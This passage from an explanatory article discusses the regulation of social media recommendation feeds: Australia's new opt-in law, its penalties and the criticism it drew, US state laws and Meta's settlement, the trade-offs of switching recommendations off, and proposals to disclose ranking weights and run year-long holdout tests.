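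The effect will depend heavily on what happens to people who close the message without answering. Press reports describe the choice as an opt-out, which would leave those people with recommended posts. The Australian Prime Minister's September announcement, *My feed, My Way*, instead describes users who "opt in" to personalised content. Meta's test of hidden like counts showed how much the default can matter. Requiring an answer would avoid this problem, though a platform could still influence the result through the prompt's wording.

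Even after removing recommended posts, a platform could still rank posts from the accounts a user follows and put the most provocative ones first, unless the regulator prevents it. The mismatch with users' values that Epstein and colleagues found on X arose among posts from accounts that users followed.

The law also requires platforms to take reasonable steps to protect users from seriously harmful material, and lets individuals and groups sue over breaches that cause them loss or damage. The maximum fine is 5% of global annual turnover or A$109.2 million, whichever is greater. Reports of the September draft gave only A$109.2 million as the maximum. For a company with a turnover of A$200 billion, the 5% limit would be A$10 billion, about 90 times that amount.

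Such a large penalty may also cause harm if the duty is vague. The American ambassador to Australia warned that companies might remove lawful posts to be safe, and the opposition leader said the law gives the government too much power. The communications minister, Anika Wells, answered similar criticism in October by saying the government had dropped a clause letting ministers define harmful content, according to The Straits Times' *Australia says it won’t let big tech have ‘unfettered’ access to kids*. Even simple rules may not work as intended. The same article reports that data from a parental-control app suggested Australians under 16 were using Instagram and TikTok more, despite a ban on their having accounts.

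In the United States, much of the regulatory activity has been in the states and the courts. Moehring and colleagues count more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 35 states between 2023 and 2024. More than a dozen became law, and opponents challenged many of those in court. In 2024, New York and California passed laws that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. The term broadly means feeds personalised with data about the user. Judges are still deciding how such rules fit with the constitutional protection of speech and with Section 230, a law that shields platforms from most liability for what users post.

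In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay roughly $18 billion to settle lawsuits by American states, according to Mint's *Australia picks new fight with social media cos?*. The agreement limits how long young users can scroll and stops them from disabling certain safety settings without a parent's approval. Neither term changes what the feed is designed to maximise, so the feed could promote the same posts as before until a teenager reached the time limit.

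The size of the settlement gives Meta a strong financial reason to prevent harm to young users. It may also give companies a reason not to investigate harm, because internal research can become evidence against them. Massachusetts has already cited Meta's test of hidden like counts in a lawsuit.

### Switching the feed off or opening it up

Safety advocates and experts asked that users be able to turn recommender systems off and that platforms reveal the metrics behind their algorithms, according to the Australian Government's *Digital duty of care summary of consultation outcomes* (2026). The best-known part of Australia's new law meets the first request.

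An off switch for recommendations is easy to explain and fairly easy to enforce. An inspector can open an account, follow five people and check whether posts from anyone else appear. This test doesn't require agreement on what users value or how to measure it.

When users switch recommendations off, the feed loses useful information about their tastes along with the harmful kind. Moehring and colleagues classify user actions on four scales: impulsive to deliberate, effortless to onerous, inferred to stated preference, and ambiguous to clear. Resharing a link without opening it is impulsive and takes no effort, while choosing to mute a topic is deliberate and clear. A user who has saved 50 recipes from strangers would no longer see new recipes from strangers if she switched recommendations off, even if she only wanted to avoid angry posts about politics.

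Turning ranking off completely has greater drawbacks, because the feed then favours accounts that post constantly and may lose the parts of the ranking formula that account for quality. Instagram's head says it leaves users less satisfied. A service where people don't follow anyone couldn't offer a feed of followed accounts. One specialist in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* objects that an all-or-nothing choice leaves out people who want a limited number of recommendations among posts from accounts they follow.

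An off switch also does little for people who don't use it. If 5% of users switch, the company can leave the feed as it is for the other 95%. It would have to improve the default feed only if enough people might otherwise switch away from it. That is unlikely because few people used most earlier controls, although a recurring prompt should get more people to switch than a hidden setting would.

Moehring and colleagues propose rules that would let platforms keep using engagement but expose how they use it:

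- Platforms would publish the data and weights in their ranking, the metrics they use for long-term user value, and the metrics by which they judge the teams that design the feed.
- Users could choose between recommender systems, at least one of which would have to be optimised for their long-term value, and could say what kinds of items they want to see or block.
- Minors would get a feed designed for their long-term value by default. If a platform didn't know enough to build one, it would have to give them a feed without personalisation.
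- Platforms would continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the overall results and submit to independent audits.

The group wrote these proposals with American law in mind. For other countries, it also proposes requiring platforms to optimise every user's default feed for long-term value, publish samples of the most widely seen posts and measure harm to groups at particular risk. Not every member agrees with every detail.

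X's release of its weights shows that a company can disclose them, but people can easily misread them, as they did when working out how many likes one report cancels. To interpret the weights, a regulator would also need the typical size of each prediction. Some systems may have no such weights to publish. Moehring and colleagues describe recommenders in which engineers assign a value to each past action, such as a like or a follow, and train a neural network to produce the ranking score directly. For those systems, the assigned values would be the important thing to disclose.

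Disclosure could also help people manipulate the feed. Political parties said they had adapted to Facebook's 2018 formula, and more precise information might help them adapt faster. But professional publishers already study what works, so secrecy probably does more to protect the company from criticism than to protect ordinary users.

Disclosing how a company judges its teams would reveal more about its priorities than disclosing the weights in its ranking formula. A platform can include survey answers in that formula and still promote the managers who raise viewing time. If it had to publish its teams' targets, investors, journalists and employees could compare them with what executives say in public. According to Constantin, Meta has presented the extra time its AI gets people to spend on Instagram as a success. But publishing a target doesn't force a company to change it, and managers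 could still informally reward staff for something else.

The year-long holdouts would address the problem of short tests, though 12 months is a compromise. A year would have been long enough to detect YouTube's recovery in watch time, but perhaps not Facebook's reversal, and even a longer test wouldn't show how publishers adapt.

A bigger weakness is that the platform would choose its own measure of value. Moehring and colleagues define long-term user value by people's "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations", but they also list long-term retention among its clear signals. The experiments on habit and social pressure suggest that retention isn't always a clear signal. A company could publish an audited year-long test showing higher retention and claim that its users were better off. An auditor who checked only the arithmetic would have to approve it. The rule would work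 better if the auditor could also require user surveys, or if outside researchers could examine the data. Australia's September draft included access for approved researchers, according to Biometric Update's *Australia shifts online safety debate from age checks to platform accountability*.

All of this requires surveys, statisticians and enough users to set some aside as holdout groups. Few companies, especially small ones, have enough of all three. A law could exempt small companies, or let several share an independent panel, while still applying to the companies that already run thousands of tests a year.

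The proposed default for minors would give large companies a reason to build this capacity, because a platform that couldn't show what serves its young users would have to stop personalising their feeds. Under most current arrangements, a company that doesn't measure value can carry on as before. The incentive would work only if someone other than the company decided whether it knew enough about what serves those users.
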